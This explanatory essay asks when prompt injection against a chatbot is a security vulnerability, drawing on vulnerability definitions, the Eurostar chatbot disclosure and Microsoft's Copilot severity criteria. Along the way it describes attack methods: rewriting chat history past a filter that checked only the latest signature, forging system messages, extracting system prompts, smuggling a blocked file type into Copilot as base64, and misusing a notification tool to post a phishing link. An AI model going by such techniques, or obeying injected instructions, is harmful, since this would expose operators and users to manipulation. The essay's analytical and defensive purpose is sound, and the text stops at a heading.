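# What counts as a security vulnerability in an AI system when only the user is affected

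## Chatbots, prompt injection and the meaning of "vulnerability"

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Shops, banks and train companies run them on their websites, and most recent ones use a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The company that runs the chatbot is the operator, and the person typing is the user. Operators give their chatbots instructions, and users regularly find ways to make the chatbots ignore these instructions. Security researchers report many of these tricks as vulnerabilities. Operators often reply that the tricks harm, at most, the user.

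Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to discuss only orders and returns. A user tells the chatbot to ignore that instruction and write a poem about a pirate, and it does. No other customer notices, no data leaves the shop's systems, and the user is happy with the result. Whether the user has found a security vulnerability depends on the definition, because security specialists define the term in several ways.

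### How a chatbot puts its text together

The system prompt consists of the operator's standing instructions. Each time the user sends a message, the application combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, in that order, into one long text. If the chatbot looks things up, the application also includes the documents it finds. The model then produces a continuation of this text.

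That continuation may be a reply or a request to use a tool, which is a function the operator has connected to the model, such as looking up an order or sending an email. If it is a tool request, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. The web page then displays the reply, often turning parts of it into links, images or formatting. Tricking a chatbot into writing a poem involves no tools, but the same wording could do more harm if the chatbot can read customer files or issue refunds.

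Simon Willison's blog series *Prompt injection* uses a translation program to illustrate the underlying problem. The programmer writes an instruction to translate the following text from English into French, and the program adds whatever the user types. If the user types an instruction to ignore that and write a pirate poem in Spanish, the program produces the poem. Willison named this trick "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old attack in which a carelessly written program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text as a command.

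Database programmers can reliably prevent injection by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that everything ends up as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and that the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Applications insert markers to show who is speaking in each turn, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and training produces a strong tendency, not a guarantee. Research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), described by Willison, found that models infer who is speaking partly from the style of the text.

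Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Willison reports in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* that all 720 injection attempts failed in a test of Anthropic's coding agent, which the company commissioned in the summer of 2026. In a public challenge, 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running an older Anthropic model also failed. Willison was impressed, but he would still not deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a cleverer attempt might succeed even after thousands have failed.

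### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The pirate poem is a direct prompt injection because the user types the text that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user writes the instructions into material that the model reads while doing a task. In Willison's standard example, the user asks an assistant called Marvin to summarise the latest five emails, and one of them contains a request that Marvin forward all the user's mail to a certain address and then delete it.

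Indirect injection does not need an attacker. A system that answered questions from the documentation of Willison's software once replied as a gerbil when he asked it about the meaning of life. It had retrieved a passage of release notes containing the sample instruction "Pretend to be a witty gerbil", which Willison had written himself to demonstrate a feature.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its safety training or rules are meant to prevent, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison distinguishes this attack on the model's built-in safety filters from prompt injection, which attacks an application built on the model and requires trusted and untrusted text to be joined together. He thinks the usual harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, whereas the harm from an injection depends on what the application can access.

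OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security risks and attack techniques, instead treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out. Willison himself concedes that the two overlap a good deal, because many operators write their safety rules into the system prompt, where an injection can override them. The shop's poem is still an easy case. It is a direct injection and not a jailbreak, because it breaks the operator's instruction but no safety rule.

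### What counts as a vulnerability

The best-known public catalogue of software flaws is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability in two parts. The first part covers an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality fails when people read what they should not, integrity fails when they change data or how the system works without permission, and availability fails when authorized users lose access to the service. The second part covers any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".

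ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on disclosing vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability only in terms of policy. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 29147:2018* quotes the definition as covering behaviour or conditions in a product or service that violate an implicit or explicit security policy. Shirey's (2007) *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, usually cited as RFC 4949, also relies on policy. InterPARES Trust's *vulnerability* reproduces its definition of a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness in a system's design, implementation, operation or management that someone could exploit to violate the system's security policy.

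The glossary entry for *vulnerability* from NIST, the American standards institute, lists eighteen definitions from different publications, several of them nearly identical. The most common defines a vulnerability only as a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger.

| Definition | Harm or loss | Security policy | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program, first half | Negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
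| CVE Program, second half | Not mentioned | Violation, explicit or implicit | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 29147, quoted by ANSI | Not mentioned | Violation, explicit or implicit | Not mentioned |
| RFC 4949, by Shirey | Not mentioned | Violation | Not mentioned |
| NIST, commonest wording | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NIST, from CNSSI 4009-2022 | A security incident, or else a policy violation | Violation, as the alternative | Not mentioned |
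| NIST, from NISTIR 7435 | Failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NIST, from NISTIR 7511 | Only "unintended behavior" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of these definitions requires a third party, meaning anyone besides the user and the operator. An operator therefore can't show that a report falls outside them by replying that no other customer was harmed. But the poem is not necessarily a vulnerability. It probably is one under the NISTIR 7511 wording, because a flaw permitted behaviour that nobody intended, but nearly every software bug would also qualify. Under the first half of the CVE definition, it is hard to see what the shop lost, since nobody read anything private and the shop's records and service are unchanged.

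The policy definitions are the difficult ones because they depend on whether "discuss only orders and returns" is a security policy. That looks more like telling a shop assistant to stay on topic. An instruction never to reveal one customer's address to another would clearly be a security policy. Both instructions could appear in the same system prompt, and the model would receive them in the same way.

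### Chen's test: what did the attacker gain?

An example from older software shows how the terms weakness, vulnerability, attack and severity relate. Suppose a program copies a file name typed by the user into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length. A name that is too long overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker can craft one that makes the program run code of their choosing. The missing check is a weakness, a type of flaw found in many products. It is a vulnerability in a particular product if exploiting it there has a security impact. Supplying the crafted name is the attack. Severity is a separate estimate of how bad a successful attack would be, usually a score from 0 to 10 on the CVSS scale.

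Prompt injection has its own entry in CWE, the companion catalogue of weakness types. The entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes products that build prompts from external data in a way that causes the model to fail to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. Nearly any chatbot might fit that description, but this doesn't settle whether a given chatbot has a vulnerability.

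Raymond Chen, a long-serving Windows developer, used the file-name bug to make this point in Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2006). The person at the keyboard can already run any code they like. Chen lists seven steps for running code through the exploit, but only two for the easy way, which is to write the program and run it. On this view, calling the bug a security hole is like calling a house insecure because a burglar can open the windows from the inside. The bug becomes a security hole when it lets someone do what they normally could not, which happens if the vulnerable program runs with higher privileges than the attacker or if the crafted input can arrive from a stranger on the internet.

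CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, includes much the same idea in its working description. Its *Vulnerability* refers to a feature that lets an attacker take actions not otherwise available to them.

In a 2023 Microsoft post with the same main title, Chen later reduced the test to three questions: who is the attacker, who is the victim, and what has the attacker gained? He was assessing a report about editing a configuration file in a user's own folder so that a program would run a command. Only that user or an administrator could edit the file. A user who did so would be attacking themselves, and an administrator could already do anything to that user.

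These questions depend on the idea of a security boundary, a line between people, accounts or programs that a system is supposed to enforce. Another Microsoft post (2023) says that a local administrator who signs in as someone else on the same computer crosses no boundary, because the administrator already controls that machine and the impersonation doesn't work on other machines.

Vendors have considerable say over what counts as a security boundary. When people found ways to bypass the permission prompts in Windows Vista, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft replied that the prompts did not define a security boundary, so bypasses were not security bugs "regardless of ease or scope", according to Neowin's *Microsoft*. This position is coherent, but it also lets a company decline a report by saying it never promised the protection that failed. A user who saw the prompt and felt protected might fairly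 object.

Public records do not always follow Chen's test. A flaw in the text editor Notepad++ received a CVE record and a severity score of 8.4, although the attack involved replacing one of the program's files in a folder whose default permissions were correct. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) relays the objection that an attacker who could do this could replace the whole program. A severity score estimates damage on the assumption that the attack makes sense, so a high score is not evidence that the attacker gained anything.

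Testing for a vulnerability by what the attacker has gained needs some care when the product is a chatbot. Chen's self-attackers own the computer, or at least the account, so they can already do what the exploit seems to let them do. The shop's user owns neither, because the chatbot runs on systems that the operator controls and pays for. That user is closer to a stranger on the internet than to someone attacking their own computer or account, so being a legitimate user doesn't by itself mean that they gained nothing. The poem gained the user almost nothing, just a few lines of verse at the shop's expense, but if the same trick had produced another customer's order history, the user would plainly have gained something.

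### Self-XSS, the older parallel

A similar argument arose in web security long before chatbots. In cross-site scripting, or XSS, a website puts a visitor's text in a page without making it harmless, and a browser runs the text as code. If the site shows the text to other visitors, the attacker's code runs in their browsers and can, for example, steal their logged-in sessions. In self-XSS, the code runs only in the browser of the person who typed it. That person could run the same code anyway through the browser's developer tools, so by Chen's test they gain nothing.

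The faulty page is still worth fixing because it has the same weakness as the dangerous version, and a later change to the site can expose other people to it. If the shop starts storing its chats and showing them to support staff, code that used to run only for the person who wrote it will also run in an employee's browser.

Chatbots can have exactly this flaw. A user asks the model to include a script in its reply, the page displays the reply without cleaning it, and the script runs in the user's own browser. In a paper that Willison reviews, Díaz, Kern and Olive of Google warn that displaying a model's output without cleaning it can lead to cross-site scripting or data leaks. Whether this happens in a particular product depends largely on who can supply text to the model.

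### Two meanings of "only the user is affected"

In the first meaning, the user is the attacker, as with the shop's poet or anyone who runs a script in their own browser. On a mailing list, someone insisted that a Windows crash was a vulnerability because any user could trigger it in their own account. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy (2022) replied that nobody disputed that people can "attack" themselves, and that privileges matter for attacking other users. If the user is both attacker and victim, and the operator loses nothing, it is hard to find a boundary that anyone crossed.

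In the second meaning, an outsider attacks the user. The sender of the email to Marvin obtains the user's private mail, which they had no right to read, and the user may lose the originals as well. Only one person suffers, and that person is again the user, yet the answers to Chen's questions are different: the attacker and the victim are two people, and the attacker has gained access across a line between them. Companies have generally acted on such reports. Willison lists more than a dozen cases of data theft by this route, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack, and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data escaped. (Whether the flaw lies in the injection or in that channel is a dispute of its own.)

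Some cases fall in between. A stranger can publish a prompt, promise that it unlocks a discount, and wait for people to paste it into their own chatbots. The user enters the prompt, but the stranger may be the one who profits. Chen is dismissive of the equivalent in ordinary software. Microsoft (2023) describes a reported attack that required the victim to open a malicious program as "Code execution leads to code execution", meaning that an attacker who can persuade someone to run a program doesn't need a flaw. A pasted prompt differs somewhat because people expect a stranger's program to be dangerous but mostly don't expect the same of text. How far an operator should protect users from text they paste in themselves probably depends on what the chatbot can do with it. A chatbot that can send users' files elsewhere needs more protection than one that can only reply with text.

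## The Eurostar chatbot: four findings and no demonstrated victim

In 2025, Eurostar, which runs high-speed trains between London and cities such as Paris and Amsterdam, had a website chatbot that answered general enquiries. It could only reply with text and had no access to bookings or customer accounts. Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, came across it while planning a train trip, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*.

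The firm does penetration testing, which means attacking computer systems, with their owners' permission, to find flaws. Eurostar hadn't hired it, but Donald tested the chatbot under the company's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders look for security problems and report them under published rules. His post *Eurostar AI vulnerability*, which Pen Test Partners published on 22 December 2025, lists four flaws. Nobody has identified a customer harmed by any of them.

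### What Donald found

Hackaday's *Great trains not so great AI chatbot security* (2026) explains that Eurostar's web page sent the whole conversation from the user's browser on each turn. Some applications instead store the conversation on their own server and add each new message there.

Eurostar also had a guardrail, a filter that blocked unwanted messages. Donald noticed it when he asked the chatbot how it was and got a refusal. Other forbidden questions produced the same refusal, word for word, whereas a model would normally vary its wording. Cybersecurity Italia's *Quando si sfrutta un chatbot aziendale per sferrare attacchi cyber* cites this repetition as the sign of a separate filter.

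*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes the gap in this filter. When a message passed, the server could attach a cryptographic signature, a code that only the server can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the message. On the next turn, the browser sent back the whole conversation, but the server checked only the newest message's signature. Donald could therefore submit a harmless message that would pass and rewrite an earlier one to contain whatever he liked. The server then gave the rewritten conversation to the model. This required no special access, because the browser runs on the user's own computer and ordinary testing tools can edit what it sends.

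So Donald showed that he could get text past the filter. Eurostar was the one with a reason to object, since it had built the filter and was paying for the replies.

Donald then used the gap to extract the system prompt and the name of the underlying model, though the name is weak evidence because models often get their own names wrong. He wrote that the injection "did not expose other users' data". Any loss of confidentiality was Eurostar's, and specialists disagree about whether a system prompt is a secret. The concern that knowing how the chatbot works could help someone steal customers' data later was an inference.

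Eurostar had instructed the model to reply in HTML, the code that browsers turn into web pages, so that answers could include links to help articles. The next flaw was that the page displayed this HTML without removing anything dangerous. Once past the filter, Donald easily got the model to return HTML he chose. He used only harmless examples, but wrote that an attacker could use the same method to put malicious JavaScript or a phishing link inside "what looks like a legitimate Eurostar answer".

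As tested, though, only the person who had arranged that answer would see it, which makes this self-XSS. It would also be harder to trick a customer into doing this than into pasting a sentence into a chat window, because the customer would probably have to edit their own browser's traffic.

Finally, the server did not properly check the identifiers for messages and conversations. It accepted simple made-up strings in place of the long codes that the page normally used. Donald saw "a clear path" from this flaw to a more serious attack, in which one user plants a script in a conversation and another user's browser runs it. He did not carry out this attack. Pen Test Partners did not try to access other users' conversations or personal data, according to the statement in City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. This is the only attack in the post that could clearly have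 hurt another customer without a change to the chatbot, but it has the least evidence behind it.

### From report to publication

Donald emailed his findings to Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and wrote again on 18 June, but received no answer to either message. Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, an extract from a report in The Register, gives the later dates. On 7 July Ken Munro, the firm's managing partner, contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. About a week later the firm was told to use the disclosure programme, which it had already done. On 31 July it learned that Eurostar had no record of the report. Eurostar had outsourced the programme and opened a new reporting page after Donald's first email, and had lost the email in the move. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost the same way.

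During the LinkedIn exchange, Munro asked for confirmation that Eurostar had received the reports. According to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*, the head of security replied that some people see this as blackmail. That wording is a little softer than the accusation in most headlines, but it's still an odd answer to that request. Donald pointed out that blackmail requires a threat and that nobody had made one.

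Eurostar later found the original email and fixed at least some of the flaws, though accounts differ on how many. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, whereas SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) quotes Donald as still not knowing whether Eurostar had "even fully fixed every issue".

A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems, that no sensitive customer data was at risk, and that a customer login protects all data. The spokesperson also said the company had promptly addressed any issues from "early testing", which is hard to reconcile with seven weeks of lost emails. Nobody has contradicted the claim about customer data, and Donald's account is consistent with it. The claim is most convincing for bookings and account records. But people also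 type names, phone numbers and booking references into support chats, and whether anyone else could have read those depends on the identifiers Donald did not test.

### D'Angelo's objection

Michael D'Angelo responded to the post on his website, mldangelo, arguing that most of what Donald had reported was not a vulnerability. D'Angelo works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for attacking language models to find their weaknesses. In his view, a vulnerability generally requires both a crossed security boundary, such as a login, a permission or the separation between users, and a demonstrated impact, such as stolen data, a compromised account, an unauthorized action or an effect on another user.

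D'Angelo asked what bypassing the guardrail enables. The chatbot was public and had no tools or privileged access, so a user who evaded the filter could only steer the model with different text, which he called the default property of a language model. The bypass would matter if the filter had enforced user permissions. He did not think the system prompt was sensitive, and he noted that Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. The identifiers needed stricter validation, but Donald had not shown any effect on anyone else.

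He was less dismissive of the HTML flaw. He called it the clearest web security issue in the post and said Eurostar should fix it. But he rated it low severity because Donald had shown only self-XSS, which many bug bounty programmes refuse to pay for.

D'Angelo also listed what would have changed his mind. Reading another customer's chats, bookings or personal details would have qualified. So would running a script in the browser of another customer or an employee, or taking an unauthorized action such as changing a booking, issuing a refund or querying an internal system. He would also have accepted a complete chain from prompt injection, through tool misuse or a failed permission check, to actual harm.

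Pen Test Partners sells security testing, and a post about four flaws in a famous company's chatbot is good advertising. D'Angelo helps build a security testing tool, whose makers presumably benefit when companies worry about prompt injection. But he was telling companies to worry less, so his interest is harder to identify.

The two men agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. D'Angelo endorses Donald's recommendations as good engineering practice and quotes Donald's admission that the issues "weren't desperately serious". They mainly dispute whether "vulnerability" is the right word for the issues.

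The guardrail seems to meet D'Angelo's first condition. His list of boundaries includes "trust boundaries", and the line between a user's browser and a company's server is one of the oldest of these. Anything that arrives from a browser may be forged, so a server has to check it. Eurostar's server accepted text as already checked when the user had since rewritten it. The signatures also suggest that the company intended the filter as a security control, because developers who only wanted to keep users on topic would hardly need cryptography. Under definitions based on security policy, this makes the case for a vulnerability stronger than if the company had only put a line about staying on topic in a system prompt. But the rule that the filter enforced still seems to have been largely about staying on topic. The control did fail, but with very little impact, since evading it got Donald only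 a system prompt and some HTML in his own browser.

### Does a flaw have to be demonstrated?

D'Angelo's second condition confuses a flaw with the evidence for it. Whether a server will show one customer's chat to another doesn't depend on whether anybody has tested it. Taken literally, "demonstrated" implies that a flaw exposing every chat on the site isn't a vulnerability until somebody reads a stranger's conversation. The definitions from the CVE Program and the standards bodies concern what someone could do with a flaw, and none of them requires the person reporting it to have done it.

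D'Angelo probably doesn't mean this. He says he is judging what the post demonstrates, and his condition is a sensible standard for what a security firm should claim in public. If a firm announces a vulnerability when it has found a missing check and imagined the rest, readers have to take much of the claim on trust.

The condition is harder to defend where the rules forbid the demonstration. D'Angelo himself notes that testing access to other users' chats would have been out of scope, so only a tester willing to break the rules could have supplied the proof. Eurostar could have settled the matter quickly by reading its own code or trying the attack between two test sessions. It seems fairer to ask the outsider to describe the missing check precisely and give a plausible route to harm, and then to expect the operator to find out whether that route exists. If Eurostar's rules allowed it, Donald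 could also have opened the chatbot in two browsers of his own and tried to load one conversation in the other, without touching anyone else's data.

Guessing another user's conversation identifier would be impractical if the identifiers, which were UUIDs, were of the usual random kind. Each would then contain 122 random bits, which allows about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. If a million conversations were open at once and an attacker could try a billion identifiers every second, finding one of those conversations would take more than 100 trillion years on average. The missing check doesn't make this easier, because it doesn't reveal anyone else's identifier.

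It does help with a different attack. The server accepted identifiers such as "hello", so an attacker could start a conversation under an identifier they chose, plant a script in it and try to get a customer's browser to load that conversation. This would work only if Eurostar's server stored conversations and showed them to anyone who supplied the right identifier, and if the attacker could set the identifier in the customer's browser, perhaps through a link. Donald established neither condition. There is some reason to doubt that the server stored conversations for replay, since it relied on the browser to supply the history on every turn, although many companies keep copies of chats for their staff to read.

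"A clear path" was therefore too strong. The identifier flaw is best described as a suspected vulnerability that Eurostar could confirm or rule out but Donald could not. The limits on testing don't explain the lack of demonstrated harm from the guardrail bypass or the leaked prompt. Donald was free to test both fully in his own session, and he obtained nothing more valuable than the prompt.

### What forging a conversation gains

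D'Angelo's answer on the guardrail assumes that a user who rewrites the history has little more power than one who simply types. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara (2025) tested something close to this in *When AI Meets the Web*. They studied 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made components that let a small business add a chatbot to its website. Seven were for the website software WordPress. The researchers found 10,417 sites using the plugins in an August 2024 snapshot of the public web. They visited 200 of these at random and found a working chatbot on 125, so the number of live chatbots was probably nearer 6,500.

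Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, had the browser send the conversation history and did not check whether it was genuine. A visitor could alter the chatbot's earlier replies or invent new ones. Seven of the eight also let a visitor add messages with the "system" label, which normally marks the operator's instructions. Developers train models to give those instructions more weight as one of the main defences against prompt injection, so a forged label gives the attacker's text that extra weight. None of the eight showed the forged messages in the logs that website owners see.

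The researchers tried this on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request for the system prompt succeeded on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of forgery, because the forged messages also contained an explicit instruction to reveal the prompt, while the plain request only asked for it. The researchers had no copies of the real prompts, so they counted a reply as a success if it read like a system prompt.

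Their laboratory experiment was fairer. They built an imitation shop chatbot for a water bottle brand and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They attacked it with the same kind of instructions in each position, including a version that the user typed. In three separate attacks, they tried to obtain the system prompt, to get a short computer program unrelated to water bottles, and to misuse a tool that posts notifications to the company's staff. The operator's prompt was either loose, with no firm limits, or strict, with an order to refuse unrelated tasks. For the coding attack, a third version explicitly banned coding. They ran each combination ten times on each model.

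| Attack | Operator's prompt | Typed by the user | Forged chatbot reply | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write unrelated code | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Write unrelated code | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Write unrelated code | Bans coding | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Loose | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strict | 0% | 38% | 60% |
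| Misuse the notification tool | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |

The last column covers only the five OpenAI models because the others allow just one system message. Its figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the rest of the table. The clearest result is that the strict prompt stopped every typed attempt to get code, but forged replies still worked more than a third of the time. Overall, Kaya and colleagues report that forging made attacks three to eight times as effective at producing unintended behaviour such as writing code.

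These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones resist typed injections much better. It is less obvious that they would resist forgeries, because a model better trained to follow the operator's messages may well follow a forged one too. In a related test, where text from a web page ended up inside the system prompt, several of the more advanced models were the most easily misled.

So D'Angelo's answer understates what a forged history does. It gives the user a kind of control that typing often does not, which is a gain by Chen's test. But in the coding attack the user gains only some free computing, and in the prompt attack only a look at the chatbot's instructions. The researchers extracted prompts from 219 live chatbots and found that about three quarters were minor, non-sensitive variations on standard templates.

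The notification attack is more worrying. The researchers made the chatbot post a link of their choosing in a channel visible to the whole organisation, which could be used to start a phishing attack on its employees. D'Angelo would presumably count this as a vulnerability, because a stranger's message may harm someone else. Checking the chat history would not have been enough to prevent it, since typed messages alone worked in more than a third of attempts, with large differences between models. Instructing the chatbot to refuse unrelated tasks didn't help either.

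The plugin makers disagreed about how much the forgery mattered. The researchers reported it to all eight in October 2024 and heard back from four within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin moved the handling of messages to its server by December. Another chose only to log a warning when it detects a forgery, saying that some customers' workflows depend on modifying messages. That is a reasonable concern for a vendor, but the operators who install the plugin bear most of the risk.

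### The argument from future capabilities

Donald took the Eurostar flaws seriously mainly because the chatbot might later be given more access. Willing quotes him as writing that the bigger risk arises "once the chatbot is allowed to touch personal data or account details". A company may forget that a chatbot's guardrail is broken when it later adds bookings or loyalty accounts.

Companies are adding such features quickly. When Kaya and colleagues began their study in mid-2024, most website chatbots could only produce text. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots that used them. Of these, 42 had tools written by the website's own developers. Leaked descriptions of custom tools mentioned order lookups, password recovery, database access and sending email. Eurostar has since released an app inside ChatGPT, separate from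 the chatbot Donald tested, that shows trains and fares, and it plans to develop the service gradually. Travolution's *Eurostar is full steam ahead as it becomes first rail operator* reports that travellers still have to go to Eurostar's own website to book and pay.

Testing has also found serious flaws in chatbots with such features. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the bug bounty company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in bounties. Many of these chatbots can email the customer a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email so that his request seemed to come from a real customer, then typed an instruction that made the chatbot write what was in effect a phishing email and send it from the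 company's own address.

The possibility of future harm is a good reason to fix flaws early, but a weak reason to call them vulnerabilities now. Almost any bug could become dangerous if somebody connected the product to something valuable, so a definition that included possible future harm would exclude very little. The CVE definition concerns a flaw that someone can exploit in the product as it exists, and De Ceukelaire's chatbots could already send email.

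The prediction also depends on how the future chatbot decides what a user may see. If Eurostar connects it to bookings, requires customers to log in, and has the booking system itself return only the logged-in person's trips, the flaw in the chat history would be nearly harmless, because a user who forged messages would still see only their own trips. The flaw would be serious if the chatbot instead asked for a name and postcode and the model decided from the conversation whether the customer had passed the check. A user could then forge an earlier reply in which the chatbot confirms their identity, and ask for somebody else's booking.

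Eurostar could easily have removed this uncertainty by keeping the conversation on its server, as the maker of the most popular plugin did within about two months. To leave the history in the browser, it would have to check a signature on every message, and each signature would have to tie the message to its place in one particular conversation. Otherwise a user could still build a misleading history by rearranging genuine messages or copying them from another chat.

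## Copilot reports that Microsoft rejected, and what other companies accept

Microsoft publishes its criteria for which flaws in its AI products count as security vulnerabilities, including a table of severity ratings. It used them to reject four reports about Copilot, its AI assistant, from the cybersecurity engineer John Russell. BleepingComputer, a security news site, covered the dispute on 6 January 2026. According to Mynavi News' Japanese summary of the article, *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), BleepingComputer concluded that the two sides defined vulnerabilities differently, with researchers counting any risk and Microsoft looking for a clear breach of a security boundary.

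### What Russell reported

Russell extracted Copilot's system prompt by direct and indirect prompt injection, according to the security company TecnetOne. He also bypassed Copilot's file upload restrictions and ran commands in its sandbox, an isolated Linux environment.

The upload bypass attracted the most attention. Copilot refuses certain types of file but accepts text. Russell converted a file of a forbidden type to base64, a standard way of writing any file as plain text, and uploaded the result. He could then rebuild and analyse the original file inside the session.

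Other researchers disagreed about how to interpret Russell's findings. Some sided with him because he had evaded a restriction. Others blamed poor input checking and thought demanding fixes for one example at a time was unhelpful. TecnetOne also reports the view that such behaviour is a known limit of language models. One expert mentioned a similar case, in which hidden instructions in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash.

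### Microsoft's reasons

In a statement that Mynavi News translated, Microsoft said the reports were out of scope under its published criteria. It did not cite the limits of AI as a reason. It gave three examples of why a report might not qualify: nobody crossed a security boundary, the effects stayed within the finder's own environment, or the information revealed was low-privilege and not considered a vulnerability. Microsoft did not say which reasons applied to which reports, and they fit some reports better than others.

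They fit the sandbox commands best. A sandbox is meant to let code run without endangering anything outside it, and a user who runs commands there is still inside. By Chen's test, that user gains something only if the commands reach another customer's files or Microsoft's own systems, and nobody has reported that Russell's did. In August 2026, by contrast, Rubrik Zero Labs, a security company's research team, described a case where the boundary of Copilot's sandbox was crossed.

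The upload bypass is harder to judge because its seriousness depends on what the restriction was for. Microsoft may block some file types because attackers could use them to exploit the program that opens them. In that case Russell gained little by rebuilding his file in a sandbox, where a malicious file should do no harm. But an employer might also rely on the restriction to control what its staff give to Copilot. An employee who bypassed it would then break the employer's rule, and the employer would have reason to object even if nothing left the employee's session. Russell's demonstration doesn't show which purpose the restriction served.

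Extracting the system prompt by direct injection fits Microsoft's remark about low-privilege information, since the company says elsewhere that it does not consider this a vulnerability. Indirect injection is harder to classify because an outsider writes the instructions. If a document makes Copilot show its system prompt to the user, the document's author learns nothing unless the text also leaves the user's session, for example through an image link that sends it to the author's server. As described, Russell's report shows that an outsider's text could influence what Copilot does, but not that the outsider could obtain anything.

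The Word document is a better counterexample to Microsoft's position than anything on Russell's list. The attacker hides instructions that crash someone else's Copilot, so the attack doesn't affect only the attacker. The crash is also a loss of availability, though presumably a brief one. Microsoft would probably still not pay for the report, because its bounty rules generally exclude denial-of-service issues.

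### The severity table, row by row

Microsoft defines prompt injection as the ability to insert instructions that make a model generate unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". It divides the impacts into three rows.

| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf | Nothing | Critical |
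| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf | Click at least once | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | Not specified | Blank on 20 June 2026 |

An email that makes an assistant send the recipient's files to a stranger would be rated Critical if no one had to click anything, and Important if the recipient had to follow a link first. Extracting the system prompt or getting the assistant to write a pirate poem would receive neither rating, because no other user's data or account is involved.

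The bottom row, which would cover the pirate poem, is the least clear. Its severity cell was blank on 20 June 2026, and so was the one for input perturbation, which means altering a valid input so that the model gets the answer wrong. The row also doesn't quite fit the definition, because it lists influence over the output as a security impact, whereas the definition requires unintended output to lead to one. Microsoft (2025) follows the definition in a post about indirect injection, which describes data theft as a security impact that manipulated output could lead to.

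Microsoft's August 2023 announcement of the table, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, is the best guide to the missing rating. Under its reasoning, a case is out of scope if only the attacker sees the manipulated response. Severity rises if other users see the response directly or if it feeds into decisions that affect them. Suppose a supplier hides text in a brochure so that Copilot's summary recommends the supplier's product. No data leaves the reader's account and Copilot takes no action, but someone other than the attacker has been misled. This case deserves a rating on the 2023 reasoning, but the June 2026 table did not give one.

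Microsoft has also changed its definition. In 2023 it used the term "command injection" and treated a command that made the model perform a completely different task as a vulnerability. The pirate poem fits that description well, so it would have been a vulnerability, but one that Microsoft put out of scope because only the attacker saw the result. The later definition requires a security impact, so the poem is probably no longer a vulnerability at all. The outcome for someone reporting it is the same, but the report would now fail because of the definition and not because of Microsoft's choice of which vulnerabilities to handle.

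Microsoft's bounty rules follow the 2023 approach and exclude injections that produce content shown only to the attacker or decisions that affect only the attacker. The rules for a Microsoft 365 Copilot hacking event in February and March 2026 also excluded injections without "a security impact on users other than the attacker". Both programmes pay only for Critical and Important flaws. At the hacking event, the maximum payout also depended on the type of flaw. A Critical flaw involving manipulated output could earn up to $8,000, while a Critical code injection could earn up to $30,000.

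Ordinary web security has a precedent for this treatment. Microsoft rates self-XSS as Low in its table for online services, which is slightly better than out of scope, though a Low rating usually earns no money either.

### Two Copilot flaws that Microsoft accepted

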